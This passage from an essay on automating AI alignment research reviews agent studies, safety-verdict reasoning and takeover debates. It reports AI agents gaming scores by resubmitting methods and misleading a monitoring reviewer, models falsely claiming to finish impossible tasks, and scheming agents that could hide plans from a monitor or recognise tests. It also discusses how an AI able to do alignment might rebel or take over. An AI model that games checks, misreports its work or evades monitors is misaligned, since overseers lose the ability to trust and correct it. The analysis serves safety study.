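In the first study, a little human guidance greatly improved the agents' results. People gave each agent a different vague direction, such as combining two known approaches, and the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. Without this guidance, the agents soon settled on a few similar approaches, and their final PGR was far lower, though still almost three times the human result. In *Import AI 454*, Anthropic co-founder Clark noted that people had therefore supplied some of the variety. He thought the real question was when machines would be able to propose good directions for themselves.

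The second study seems to answer this question, at least for tasks of this kind. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that each started from one of the human ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

They also tried giving each agent in a team a different human idea for preventing jailbreaks. To measure variety, they sorted the methods into eight families and calculated the Shannon entropy,

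H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of recent methods in family i. H is 0 bits if every method belongs to one family and 3 bits if the methods are spread evenly over all eight. Teams with five different ideas began at 1.9 bits, equivalent to an even spread over nearly four families, while teams that shared one idea began at 1.5. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. All the teams ended up near 0.4 bits, with most of their attempts in a single family, and the five ideas did not improve the final score.

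The studies may disagree for several reasons. The second used a newer model, and its agents began with a survey of the field. The form of the guidance may matter too. In early trials for the first study, agents did worse when they had to choose from a list of specific ideas than when they had only a vague direction, because many ideas that sounded good did not work.

The agents still drew on human ideas. Every team in the second study read human research first, and the agents mostly refined what they had read. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a technique that researchers published in 2023. Chen and colleagues say they tested only who should choose the direction, not whether the agents could do without human ideas.

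The agents could also produce less predictable methods when the rules required it. In two extra runs, another model rejected proposals it rated too predictable. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the best human ideas. On the benchmarks, the novel methods did at least as well as the usual ones. In the Petri audits, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the usual one, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse and barely improved on the untrained model.

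This is modest evidence that models can go beyond the standard approaches. But a language model judged the novelty, and all these methods were new ways to reach a target people had chosen.

### A weaker model that trains a stronger one

Both studies mainly used a strong model to improve much smaller ones, but the plan to automate alignment depends on weaker models improving stronger ones. In one early attempt at this, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write training data that would reduce all ten failures at once in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model.

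In about 60 hours, the automated researcher tried more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap in a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes this solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

That comparison covers only the ten failures in the audit, so it does not show that the solution could replace Anthropic's training. The 65% is also the best of many attempts, measured on the same audit whose results Sonnet 5 was trying to improve. The two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. The result fits a plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which each generation of models helps align a slightly stronger one, but it provides little evidence about larger gaps in ability.

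### Cheating under closer supervision

Chen and colleagues designed their study to resist the tricks from the first. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, so they couldn't work out the answers by changing one prediction at a time. After each run, a copy of Opus 4.8 read the agents' reasoning and actions. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%.

In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases fell into more than one group. Resubmission was the only kind of cheating that reached the top three on a leaderboard, and none of the methods the paper reports came from cheating.

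These figures are encouraging, but they include only the cheating that the monitor noticed. The monitor often relied on agents openly writing down what they were doing, as when one wrote that resubmitting was "just a lottery". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A scheming agent would try hard, and it would have a reason to leave its plans out of its written reasoning.

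### Research without a score

People had done a lot of work before either group of agents started. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for each candidate benchmark. They also discarded benchmarks that were too easy, too hard or too small for a given model. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit.

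In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates running experiments from deciding what to measure. He groups metric design with conceptual research, even though it is often the hardest part of experimental work. On this view, both studies automated experiments after people had done much of the conceptual work. TasteVal also supplied the research questions, so it does not fill this gap.

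Agents do less well when they have to decide what would count as success. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, with almost no practical help. But expert reviewers found the papers weak. They said one paper studied traits that seemed hand-picked and used a possibly circular measure, while the other made no original positive contribution. The agents raised similar objections in their own final reviews, so they could apparently recognise these problems but had not fixed them.

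*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reaches a similar diagnosis from 800 attempts at 100 research tasks in seven fields. It sorts the failures into 45 patterns and traces many of them to one limitation: agents don't reliably check their conclusions against their findings, act on a mismatch, or ask whether their approach made sense. Scoring only the final result can miss this because a faulty process sometimes produces a good score.

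Building the score is hard to automate. *Aligning Autoresearch* (late October 2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. It also found that research agents were not good enough at locating exactly where an agent had exploited its scoring. Auditors in an earlier study caught every known case of gaming, but they followed written criteria and did not have to locate each exploit.

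Scores may also take longer to obtain. The agents in the second study could try 150 methods because each took about half an hour to train. Chen and colleagues warn that more serious failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each trial took a week, a team of five agents would need 30 weeks to run 150 trials. The agents also have nothing to work on when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

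Anthropic has released the code for both studies, but as of early December 2026 no outside group appears to have published a replication of either. An outside replication would be valuable because Anthropic built the agents, most of the monitors and many of the tests.

### General models with narrow tasks

People could separate these tasks from the rest of the alignment problem, which is the most useful result for judging whether alignment is AGI-complete. An agent did not need a theory of human values to make a small model less sycophantic, or a plan for superintelligence to improve weak-to-strong supervision. This supports the view that alignment research divides into parts, at least where there is a good way to measure progress on a part.

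As with the year's mathematical results, though, success by a general model like Claude does not show that a narrow system could do the work. The studies contain a few hints about how much breadth the work needs. In single trial runs on sycophancy, removing the survey of earlier research cut the result from 29.4% to 20.7% of the gap, while removing internet access made no measurable difference. The agents therefore seem to have benefited from knowing the relevant research, which is knowledge of one field.

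Wen and colleagues also considered a much simpler search, which keeps the ideas with high scores, alters them and tries again. If a promising method fails because of a bad setting, such a program has only the low score to go on and may abandon the idea, whereas Claude can read the training logs, find the cause and fix it. Leaving such decisions to the language model seemed to work better in early trials, but the team did not test this at full scale.

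Diagnosing a failed training run takes skill, but it may not require anything close to general intelligence. Researchers could test the exclusion claim directly by giving the same tasks to a system trained only on code and machine learning research.

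## Whether partial results can be combined into a verdict of safety

Automated researchers may keep producing useful partial results, such as a method that makes models less sycophantic, an audit that finds no hidden aim, or a proof about debate. But before developers release a more capable model, someone has to decide whether these results together show that it is safe. If any part of alignment needs general intelligence, it may be this decision, because relevant evidence could come from any field.

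In a May 2026 paper written at the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment could fail at this step even if none of the AIs is scheming.

### The overall safety assessment

In this plan, copies of Agent N help people align its successor, Agent N+1. This work produces an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate, based on all the evidence, of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2.

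The assessment has to show a low risk and be calibrated. Of the models that assessors call 99% likely to be safe, about 99 in 100 should be safe. The assessment can be a structured argument, a risk report or just one person's judgement.

A scheming agent could sabotage this process. Researchers might also find no way to align the next model, but then they would know that they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside. They worry that everyone might work honestly and still produce evidence that looks convincing but is wrong.

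One source of error is that researchers can't measure whether a powerful model would betray its developers without giving it a real chance to do so. They therefore measure proxies, such as scores on honesty tests or the behaviour of models with planted flaws, and then judge what the results imply. If a probe of a small model's internal activity catches 95% of the lies that researchers told the model to tell, they still don't know whether the probe will catch lies that a much larger model chooses to tell.

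Scientists have often drawn wrong conclusions from partial results. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves, and gave it up only after the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. They were able to correct the mistake because they could keep testing. With alignment, an overoptimistic assessment could lead developers to release a misaligned model before anyone finds the mistake.

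*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts alignment with aerospace, where engineers can work towards a numerical risk target. Alignment researchers have no base rates and no manageable list of the ways a model could fail, and the systems they study keep changing. They can still borrow the principle that worse outcomes call for stronger evidence.

### Ten checks with one shared flaw

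Developers might run ten checks on a new model, each of which misses a misaligned model 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss a misaligned model is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Dung and Mai (2025) use the same figures for ten layers of protection in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, and point out that if the layers always fail together, the chance that all ten fail is still 10%.

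The truth is probably somewhere in between. Say that 5% of misaligned models can recognise when somebody is testing them, and that this defeats every check. Then

P(all ten miss) = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × q¹⁰ ≈ 5%,

where q is each check's miss rate for the other models. It must be about 5.3% for each check to miss 10% overall, which makes the second term negligible. The risk of a false all-clear is 500 million times higher than the independent calculation suggests, yet every check has exactly the miss rate that its designers reported.

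Suppose that an aligned model always passes, and that developers initially think there is a 20% chance the model is misaligned.

| What the model has passed | Remaining chance that it is misaligned |
|---|---|
| One check | 2.4% |
| Ten independent checks | 1 in 40 billion |
| Ten checks with the shared flaw | 1.2% |
| A hundred checks with the shared flaw | 1.2% |
| The ten flawed checks, plus one poor check without the flaw | 0.6% |

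The poor check in the last row misses half of all misaligned models, but it reduces the risk about as much as nine of the better checks did. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer techniques that fail in unusual circumstances to more reliable ones that fail together.

They also compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three techniques that are easy to add to current training (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong supervision) shared almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven depend on a model's good behaviour in training carrying over to new situations. They based the comparison on argument rather than measurement, and call it exploratory.

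The reasoning that combines the evidence can be flawed too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for a catastrophe and A for the event that the argument about its risk is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A reported risk of one in a billion is only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument leaves a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, the real risk is just over one in a million. The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. A risk estimate of one in ten billion for a new AI model is therefore not credible, however many checks the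 model has passed.

### What it takes to find the flaw

Some shared flaws are easy to look for without anything like an AGI. A simple program can flag when three studies use the same dataset. Another could run all ten checks on models with planted flaws and count how often the checks miss the same flaw.

The number of test models limits what counting can show, though. Even AuditBench had only 56 models. If each model in a set that size were caught by at least one of the ten checks, developers could be 95% confident only that all ten miss together less than about 5% of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 models, and they would have to resemble the misaligned models that training might actually produce.

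Comparing the checks in pairs can also mislead. Suppose checks A and B each miss half of all misaligned models, independently of each other, and check C misses exactly the models on which A and B agree. C also misses half, and any two of the checks are independent. But C misses every model that A and B both miss, so all three miss a quarter of misaligned models, rather than the eighth expected if all three were independent. Bowkis and colleagues warn that bodies of research can have hidden dependencies like this.

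The hardest flaws to find are assumptions that nobody thought to question. In one example, ten papers each give evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming, but all ten assume the same theory of how models acquire their personalities. If the theory is wrong, the ten papers together may provide little more evidence than one. A dependency can also appear suddenly. Once a model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it could not do so fails at the same time.

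Similarly, before 2008, many financial analysts used data from years when American house prices had mostly risen to estimate how likely mortgages were to default together. When prices fell across the country, far more borrowers defaulted at once than the analysts' models had predicted. To find the problem, somebody had to ask whether house prices could fall everywhere at the same time, a question about housing that better mathematics alone could not answer.

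This supports the breadth claim, because the knowledge that exposes a shared flaw may lie outside the field that produced the checks. It gives weaker support to the exclusion claim, because a housing specialist could have answered the question, and perhaps a narrow system trained on housing data could have too. Deciding to ask the question is harder to delegate to a specialist, but general intelligence doesn't guarantee that someone will ask it, since the analysts had general intelligence and did not.

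### Why errors in AI research may be harder to spot

Human researchers also choose bad proxies and overlook shared assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect that errors in AI-made research will be harder to find.

Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the rest. If a model makes ten kinds of mistake equally often and reviewers can recognise nine of them, training might remove those nine. The model would then make a tenth as many mistakes, but reviewers would catch none of them.

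Models may also make mistakes that no person would make, such as giving a file a name that reveals it is a test for scheming. A model might recognize a test from its wording alone, since models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from subtle clues. Copies of one model share more of their mistakes than separate people do, and they can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry. Eventually, some of their arguments may use concepts that people can't understand.

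Current models sometimes present failed work as success. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of attempts. People can still catch most of these errors fairly easily, so the figures are weak evidence about subtle errors in safety research, which are the ones that matter here.

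One reader of the paper objected that people will know AI-made research contains hidden errors and trust it less. Millions of papers would then change opinion only as much as thousands do now, which would waste a lot of work but not create false confidence. This is plausible, and it would be a much better outcome. But distrusting each paper separately is not enough. If the developers in the example assume that each check misses 30% of misaligned models instead of 10%, and still multiply the rates, they get a risk of about 1 in 170,000 that all ten checks miss, when the true risk is still 5%.

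### Outsourcing work that the customer cannot judge

The alignment researcher John Wentworth had made a broader objection three years earlier in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He describes a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another. At most two lines on a flat page can be perpendicular to each other, but the client doesn't understand this and keeps insisting. Wentworth thinks that people who hand alignment to an AI will be like this client, unable to tell what to ask for or whether they have received it.

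In Wentworth's example, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan. A colleague with interpretability tools confirms that the model's computation involves no deception, only a prediction of what text usually follows such a question. Their boss concludes that they can trust the answer. The colleague is right about the model, but it never evaluated the plan. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler.

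A client who can't tell that anything has gone wrong can't use the usual remedy of finding problems and fixing them. Hiring a better expert does not help much either, because recognising one takes some expertise. Wentworth advises people to learn more about aligning systems smarter than themselves. He expects even partial understanding to make outsourcing work better, so his argument does not show that outsourcing must fail.

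The main reply is that checking work is often easier than doing it. Most people could not design a phone, but they can tell whether one makes calls. A later review of Wentworth's essay adds that if checking were not easier, good ideas would have no advantage in open debate, and a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone else.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano to this question. He thinks most of the things in his house are worse than they should be in ways buyers don't notice, so manufacturers have no reason to fix them. He also describes a product that works only if all 100 workers do their jobs correctly. When it fails, a worker may be unable to tell whether their own part was to blame. He still gives outsourced alignment some chance of success, but does not expect it to work in most cases.

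People who think checking is easy often have NP problems in mind. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that these are a biased sample, because their solutions are easy to check by definition. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone who sees only the product will find it very hard to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. The check becomes easy if the person who made the number also hands over the primes. A client can therefore make checking easier by refusing work that arrives without the evidence needed to check it.

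In alignment, the principle that checking is easier than doing is more useful for rejecting a model than for showing that it is safe, which is what developers need in order to deploy it. An AI that reports a security hole in a program can demonstrate the hole, but an AI that reports no holes has nothing comparable to show unless it can supply a formal proof. The claim that a model is safe is likewise a claim that something is absent. Developers could have AI critics search for problems until they stop finding any, but, as with HAWK, a long search that finds nothing can miss a serious flaw.

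### Training an AI to seek the truth

In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer (2025) answers Wentworth by proposing that people grade how an AI investigates a question instead of whether they agree with its conclusion. Graders would check whether the AI changes its mind when the evidence changes and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. They would use questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment, and avoid topics like gun control.

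Developers would train several such agents in slightly different ways. To decide whether to deploy a new model, they would have the agents do the equivalent of many months of human research, debate the results and give a joint answer. Developers could test the agents beforehand by withholding everything written after 2020 and seeing whether the agents forecast later events better than people and rediscover later findings. Clymer thinks the answers only have to be better than the ones people would reach by themselves.

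The proposal depends on the agents starting out about as honest in their work as human researchers, staying that way as the research gets harder, and carrying good habits over from questions people can grade to questions they can't. Clymer accepts that AIs might be badly sycophantic by default, and says developers still need other research to rule out serious misalignment at the start.

One critic replied that an AI could learn to look as though it were weighing evidence carefully, and that people would find this as hard to judge as the research itself. The critic also saw a wide, messy range between honest work and plotting, including AIs with no settled goals. Clymer answered that people are like this too, and that he would expect them to solve the problem if they had a very long time. The critic thought most groups of people would turn to something else instead.

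Clymer's plan still requires a safety verdict, because developers have to trust the agents before they can rely on their advice. But the first verdict would be easier to reach, since it would concern agents of roughly human ability, much of whose work people can still check. If the agents on the panel all began as the same model and learned from similar graders, their agreement would be less reassuring, because they could share a flaw as the ten checks could.

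Participants in the discussion under Clymer's post also distinguished using AIs to speed up research from deferring to them. One guessed that AIs able to do week-long programming tasks, but with no interesting ideas, could make safety work five to ten times faster. Such AIs would not be fit to judge whether a system is safe. The same participant guessed that a huge amount of ordinary machine learning research, done very well, could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. Another participant raised the problem of correlated evidence, objecting that the various methods would tend to succeed or fail together.

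### Two ways to train for the verdict

Bowkis and colleagues leave two routes open for training AIs to make judgements that people can't reliably grade.

One approach is generalisation, which means training a model on easier tasks and relying on the skill to carry over to harder ones. For example, researchers might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it becomes good at designing an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. If the existing tests do not measure honesty, the model will have learned to predict the wrong thing.

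Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the paper, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he trusts generalisation less than many people at AI companies do. Around 2022, he worked on a Google DeepMind model that had learned to avoid racism when answering factual questions. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving concedes that newer models generalise better, but says that Claude Fable recently mistook a question about his rental contract for something like a cyberattack.

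His deeper worry is that all the reassuring evidence comes from models that people can still supervise. He compares training a model against human judges to training a Go program against an opponent of fixed strength. The program learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a stronger one. If the model trains for long enough, it might similarly learn what satisfies the judges instead of what is true.

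The other route is scalable oversight, a family of methods, including debate, for helping people supervise AIs more capable than themselves. Most of these methods split a hard judgement into easier ones. In a safety assessment, one of the smaller questions might be how much we can learn about Agent N+1 from an experiment on a model with a planted flaw, and experts could easily disagree about that. Splitting still helps if each small question is easier than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment.

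The answers must also be combined. In the original form of debate, a claim rests on a chain of deductive steps, so combining the answers is simple. In a safety assessment, each answer is a probability that may depend on the others, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no satisfactory way to combine them. They suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which are scored by how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have less to read and fewer dependencies to account for. But an error shared across the original research could survive, because the score rewards agreement with that research.

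Irving also said there is still no good solution to obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the flaw, even though he helped devise the newer debate rules meant to address them. He thinks the problem could affect every form of scalable oversight. Experiments with today's models may not resolve this, because their debates lose accuracy after a few turns.

Irving and Jacob Pfau have since helped found Resolution, a non-profit that combines mathematical theory with experiments, partly so that researchers can use each to detect false progress in the other. This is sensible when evidence is correlated, since proofs and experiments tend to fail for different reasons. The proofs will concern simplified models of AI, so they can't settle the question alone. The founders are also not confident that automated research will succeed in time.

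### Whether a narrow system could give the verdict

A task can be hard to check without being hard to do. A hypothetical program, small and extremely narrow, reads a few thousand numbers from inside a model and prints either "scheming" or "not scheming". By luck or good design, it is right about every model anyone will ever build.

But nobody could confirm this by testing the program. Testers would need models whose aims they already knew, including models more capable than people, and they wanted the program because the aims of such models are hard to know. Solving alignment includes having good reason to trust the method, so the program alone would not be a solution.

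Replacing the program with an AGI would not remove this difficulty. If people cannot tell whether the program's verdict is right, they have no independent way to tell whether the AGI's is right either. The AGI could explain its reasons, which would help if people could follow them, but it would also be better at producing convincing reasons for a false verdict. The difficulty of checking a verdict therefore does not support the claim that only a general system could do the work.

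A narrow program may even have the advantage, because researchers could take a small program apart, work out what it measures and perhaps prove something about when it fails. They would still need to decide whether the proof's assumptions hold for the model they are assessing, and that decision may well take general intelligence. People could supply that intelligence themselves as long as they can understand the evidence.

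## Whether an AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous

Where people's judgement is not good enough, they will want an AI with better judgement, and such an AI might already be able to do great harm. The most important version of the danger claim is that no AI will be able to solve alignment until AIs can do serious harm.

The claim that an AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous is about what the AI could do. It might never want to do great harm, but developers would have to rely on its good intentions before they knew how to guarantee them. "Serious harm" can also mean anything from breaking into a company's computers to taking control of the world, and an AI may become capable of some kinds of harm before it can solve alignment and others only afterward.

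### One scale or several abilities

The claim is simplest if capability is a single scale. Let S be the level at which an AI can solve alignment and D the level at which it can do serious harm. If S is below D, any system between the two levels is both useful and safe. If D is at or below S, no such system exists, and better training can't create one because it can only move a system up or down the scale.

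Real systems have many abilities, which can improve at different rates. Here are two invented systems, scored from 0 to 10 on four abilities.

| Ability | Needed to solve alignment | Needed for serious harm | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing experiments | 8 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Judging arguments | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Breaking into computers | 2 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Working alone for weeks | 4 | 7 | 5 | 8 |

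System A could solve alignment but could not do serious harm, and the reverse is true of System B. A single scale would not show this difference, because both systems score 25 in total. Which kind arrives first depends on what developers train AI systems to do.

But training may be unable to produce System A, whose best and worst scores are six points apart, because practice at one task often improves others. Suppose training can keep an ability at most *g* points below the strongest. An AI that solves alignment needs a score of 8 in something, so all its other scores are at least 8 − *g*. If *g* is 1, it scores at least 7 at breaking into computers and at working alone, so it is dangerous. If *g* is 2, developers could hold both scores at 6, and the AI would not be dangerous.

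The table is too favorable to System A in one way, because it lists only one route to serious harm. An AI might also manipulate people or help somebody make a weapon. To be safe, it has to be too weak to cause serious harm by any of these routes, so each new route adds another ability that developers have to limit.

### The search for good plans

In September 2021, AI researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the order of these thresholds in an online chat. Ngo was more optimistic, partly because he expected AIs to be doing most of the alignment work at some point. He suggested using an early AGI to make faster progress on alignment than people can.

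Yudkowsky replied that solving alignment was one of the more dangerous things to ask an AI to do. He expected the first developers of AGI to have between three months and two years before others built one that destroyed the world, so they would have to use theirs to prevent that. He would rather they used it to engineer microscopic machines, though he considered that lethally dangerous too. Solving alignment seemed worse to him because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

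Behind this is a view of what hard problems have in common. Yudkowsky described them as searches. The AI considers possible actions *x*, predicts the result *f*(*x*), gives that result a score *V*, and chooses

the *x* for which *V*(*f*(*x*)) is highest.

If *x* is a training method, *f* might predict how the trained model will behave and *V* might score how honest it is. But the search works the same way whatever *V* measures. If *V* measured the AI's own power instead, the search would find ways to gain power. Yudkowsky compared this to driving. An AI trained to drive red cars superbly would also be able to drive blue ones, though at best it might refuse to.

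He also didn't think it would help to have the AI write plans for people to carry out. In a comment on a document that Ngo wrote later that month, he pointed out that such an AI becomes an agent as soon as somebody connects its output to a motor, because it has already done the hard part of finding a plan that works.

The comparison with cars is weaker than it looks, because changing *V* is not enough unless *f* also covers whatever the AI is trying to influence. A system that can predict only how small neural networks respond to training cannot search for a lie that would fool a security guard. Yudkowsky allowed for a similar intermediate case, an AI that reasons about cause and effect in a single domain that its designers programmed in, but he doubted that anyone could do enough with it to save the world.

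He made one clear exception, for proving theorems. A system might become superhuman at formal proofs by memorising a huge number of shallow patterns and searching widely, without ever understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. If a machine-checkable proof could save the world, he would have made that the main line of research at once. Science looked harder to him for three reasons:

- People have to understand the results and judge them, whereas a computer can check a proof.
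- The AI has to form hypotheses about the real world.
- It has to plan experiments, which means searching for actions that will have particular consequences.

An AI that only analysed data collected by others would avoid the third problem. He put it somewhere between mathematics and active science.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, so the proof that Alpöge and Claude found in 2026 doesn't count against him. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are a better test of his view, since they formed hypotheses, planned experiments and learned from the results. They did useful work of the kind that worried him, and no catastrophe followed. This is some evidence for Ngo's view that an AI can have a little of the ability to plan in the real world without having a lot. Yudkowsky had answered that the amount hardly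 matters, just as making one mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would have been about as impossible as making millions, because either would have needed the same missing technology. The automated researchers also worked on small models with a score to guide them, and solving alignment may need much more planning ability than they had.

Ngo also proposed limiting how long an AI can reason coherently. Developers could train it on experiments that last a few hours or days, so that it reasons well over that span but not over a month. Yudkowsky said that such limits were among his tactics, though he did not think they would remove the danger. He recalled a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and could then handle about 4,000. If coherence over time extended as easily, an AI trained on three-day projects could keep working for a month.

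Yudkowsky said that his model of intelligence rules out very little in principle, and that he was concerned with what would happen first with methods resembling those of 2021. Because he didn't present the order as a law of nature, a clever design does less to refute his position than it otherwise would, and a change in how developers train AIs does more.

### General intelligence as a threshold

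Thane Ruthenis, who compared general intelligence to Turing-completeness, argues for a fixed order for a different reason. He says people can form a mental model of practically anything, even things evolution never prepared them for, such as chess strategies, markets and quantum mechanics, and then use it to make plans. He thinks a system without this ability is useless for serious intellectual progress, while a system with it can also apply it to its own situation, so a genius engineer would also be a genius schemer. If he is right, S and D are the same point on the single scale.

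One reader offered a different mathematical comparison. The sum

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

is 2 when r is 0.5, 5 when r is 0.8, and 10 when r is 0.9. At r = 1 it becomes infinite. There is a real threshold here, but the sum grows a great deal before reaching it. If intelligence is like this, a system just short of generality could be very useful, and the existence of a threshold wouldn't show that S and D coincide.

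Another reader asked why an AI that crosses the threshold should be so dangerous, when people have already crossed it and hardly any of them could take over the world. A defender can answer that an AI could run faster than a person and make thousands of copies of itself. That is true, but it means the danger comes partly from speed and the number of copies, which developers can limit separately.

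Ngo doubted that there is a threshold at all. His document begins with AI's past "grand challenges", such as chess, which people once considered the pinnacle of human reasoning. The program that mastered chess was useless for nearly everything else, and the systems that succeeded at Go, the video games StarCraft and Dota, and protein folding were also far from general. He expected this pattern to continue until AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research.

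He was right that these abilities would come early. But the later successes came from broad language models, so they support his point less than chess does. All five of his examples also had a clear measure of success, which alignment as a whole lacks.

His other argument compares humans with chimpanzees, whose brains are very similar to ours. He thought the two lines separated too recently for humans to have evolved a completely new way of thinking. He attributed the difference to humans' larger brains, some small adaptations that make children good at learning from others, and a rich culture to learn from. On this account, chimpanzees have fairly general intelligence, but their evolution never directed it toward science. Similarly, an AI trained only to answer questions might find it very hard to influence the world, because its training never directed its intelligence toward doing so.

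Beth Barnes, also commenting on the document, was not convinced, because predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her much more alike than living among chimpanzees and doing science. Her objection is a good one, since an AI that can predict exactly what a guard will believe already has most of what it needs to deceive him. The objection applies less to an AI that has learned to predict only experiments on other AIs, though that AI would also be less help with the parts of alignment that involve people.

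### Leike's minimal researcher

In 2022 Leike proposed a target that looks much like System A. He called it a minimal viable product for alignment, a term Carlsmith later borrowed. It is an AI just good enough at research, and just aligned enough, to help people align more capable AIs. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many more ideas at once. It would not need to act in the physical world or use the open internet. It could even withhold some of its knowledge, as long as it was sometimes helpful.

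Leike noted that most day-to-day work in experimental alignment resembles ordinary machine learning research, so an AI that speeds up alignment research might speed up machine learning research even more. This is a problem for System A too. It can't break into computers, but it is excellent at designing experiments and might help somebody build a system that can. One commenter on Leike's proposal gave about even odds that AIs would become better than people at advancing AI before they had made the needed progress on alignment.

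### Smart enough to help and too weak to rebel

Joe Rogero, some of whose writing MIRI has published, argued in October 2025 that any AI smart enough to solve alignment will also be smart enough to rebel. He was responding to Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who had imagined handing safety work to AIs that outperform the best human experts in AI research, philosophy and most other work done on computers.

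Rogero gave about 60% odds that these abilities, at the speed and scale of modern AI, would be enough to take over the world. He gave over 90% odds that an AI able to solve alignment would wonder why it should do so.

Rogero supported the second figure by arguing that any set of human instructions contains conflicts and ambiguities. An AI can't ask about all of them, so it has to be good at reconciling competing aims, and it could apply that skill to its own aims. Its job would also involve spending the equivalent of years thinking about what motivates AIs, so it would very likely discover any difference between its goals and its developers' goals. Even if some level of capability avoided these problems, Rogero thought the range would be narrow and that companies racing for more capable systems would not stop there.

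This is a persuasive account of why a misaligned researcher would eventually discover its misalignment. It is less persuasive that the researcher would be misaligned at all. Greenblatt asked why Rogero assumed this, and Rogero replied that the assumption was part of the plan, since anyone who could make a powerful AI without misaligned goals wouldn't need it to solve alignment.

Greenblatt disagreed. He accepted that people would find it hard to align wildly superhuman AIs directly, but thought it might be much easier to align AIs that are only just capable enough to take over the research. Those AIs would then have to align systems somewhat more capable than themselves, and so on. He also used a lower standard than Rogero, who counted an AI as aligned only if it would steer the future as people would want after long reflection. Greenblatt counted an AI as aligned if it reliably pursues its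 intended aims while people rely on it for safety research. His usage is nearer to the ordinary definition of alignment, and it makes it more plausible that people could align the first of these AIs.

Greenblatt agrees with Rogero that complete automation of safety work, or something very close to it, would require dangerous AIs. He wrote that if people handed all safety work to AIs that turned out to be misaligned, the AIs could take over, almost by definition. But he denies that this defeats the plan, because people could first get a lot of help from weaker AIs under close supervision and use it to align the ones they later have to trust. Rogero doubted this because nobody knows how to give an AI specific goals, and he thought that was as true of weak AIs as of strong ones.

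Risk also accumulates over a chain of handovers. If each generation has a 98% chance of aligning the next, the chance that ten handovers all succeed is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The odds improve if each generation is better at alignment than the last. If the risk of failure starts at 2% and halves each time, the chance that every handover succeeds stays at about 96%, however long the chain. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which Greenblatt wrote with Julian Stastny, relies on this kind of improvement. They are fairly confident that it is possible but unsure how good the first AI would have to be. If that first AI is scheming, the chain fails from the start.

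### Changing the order on purpose

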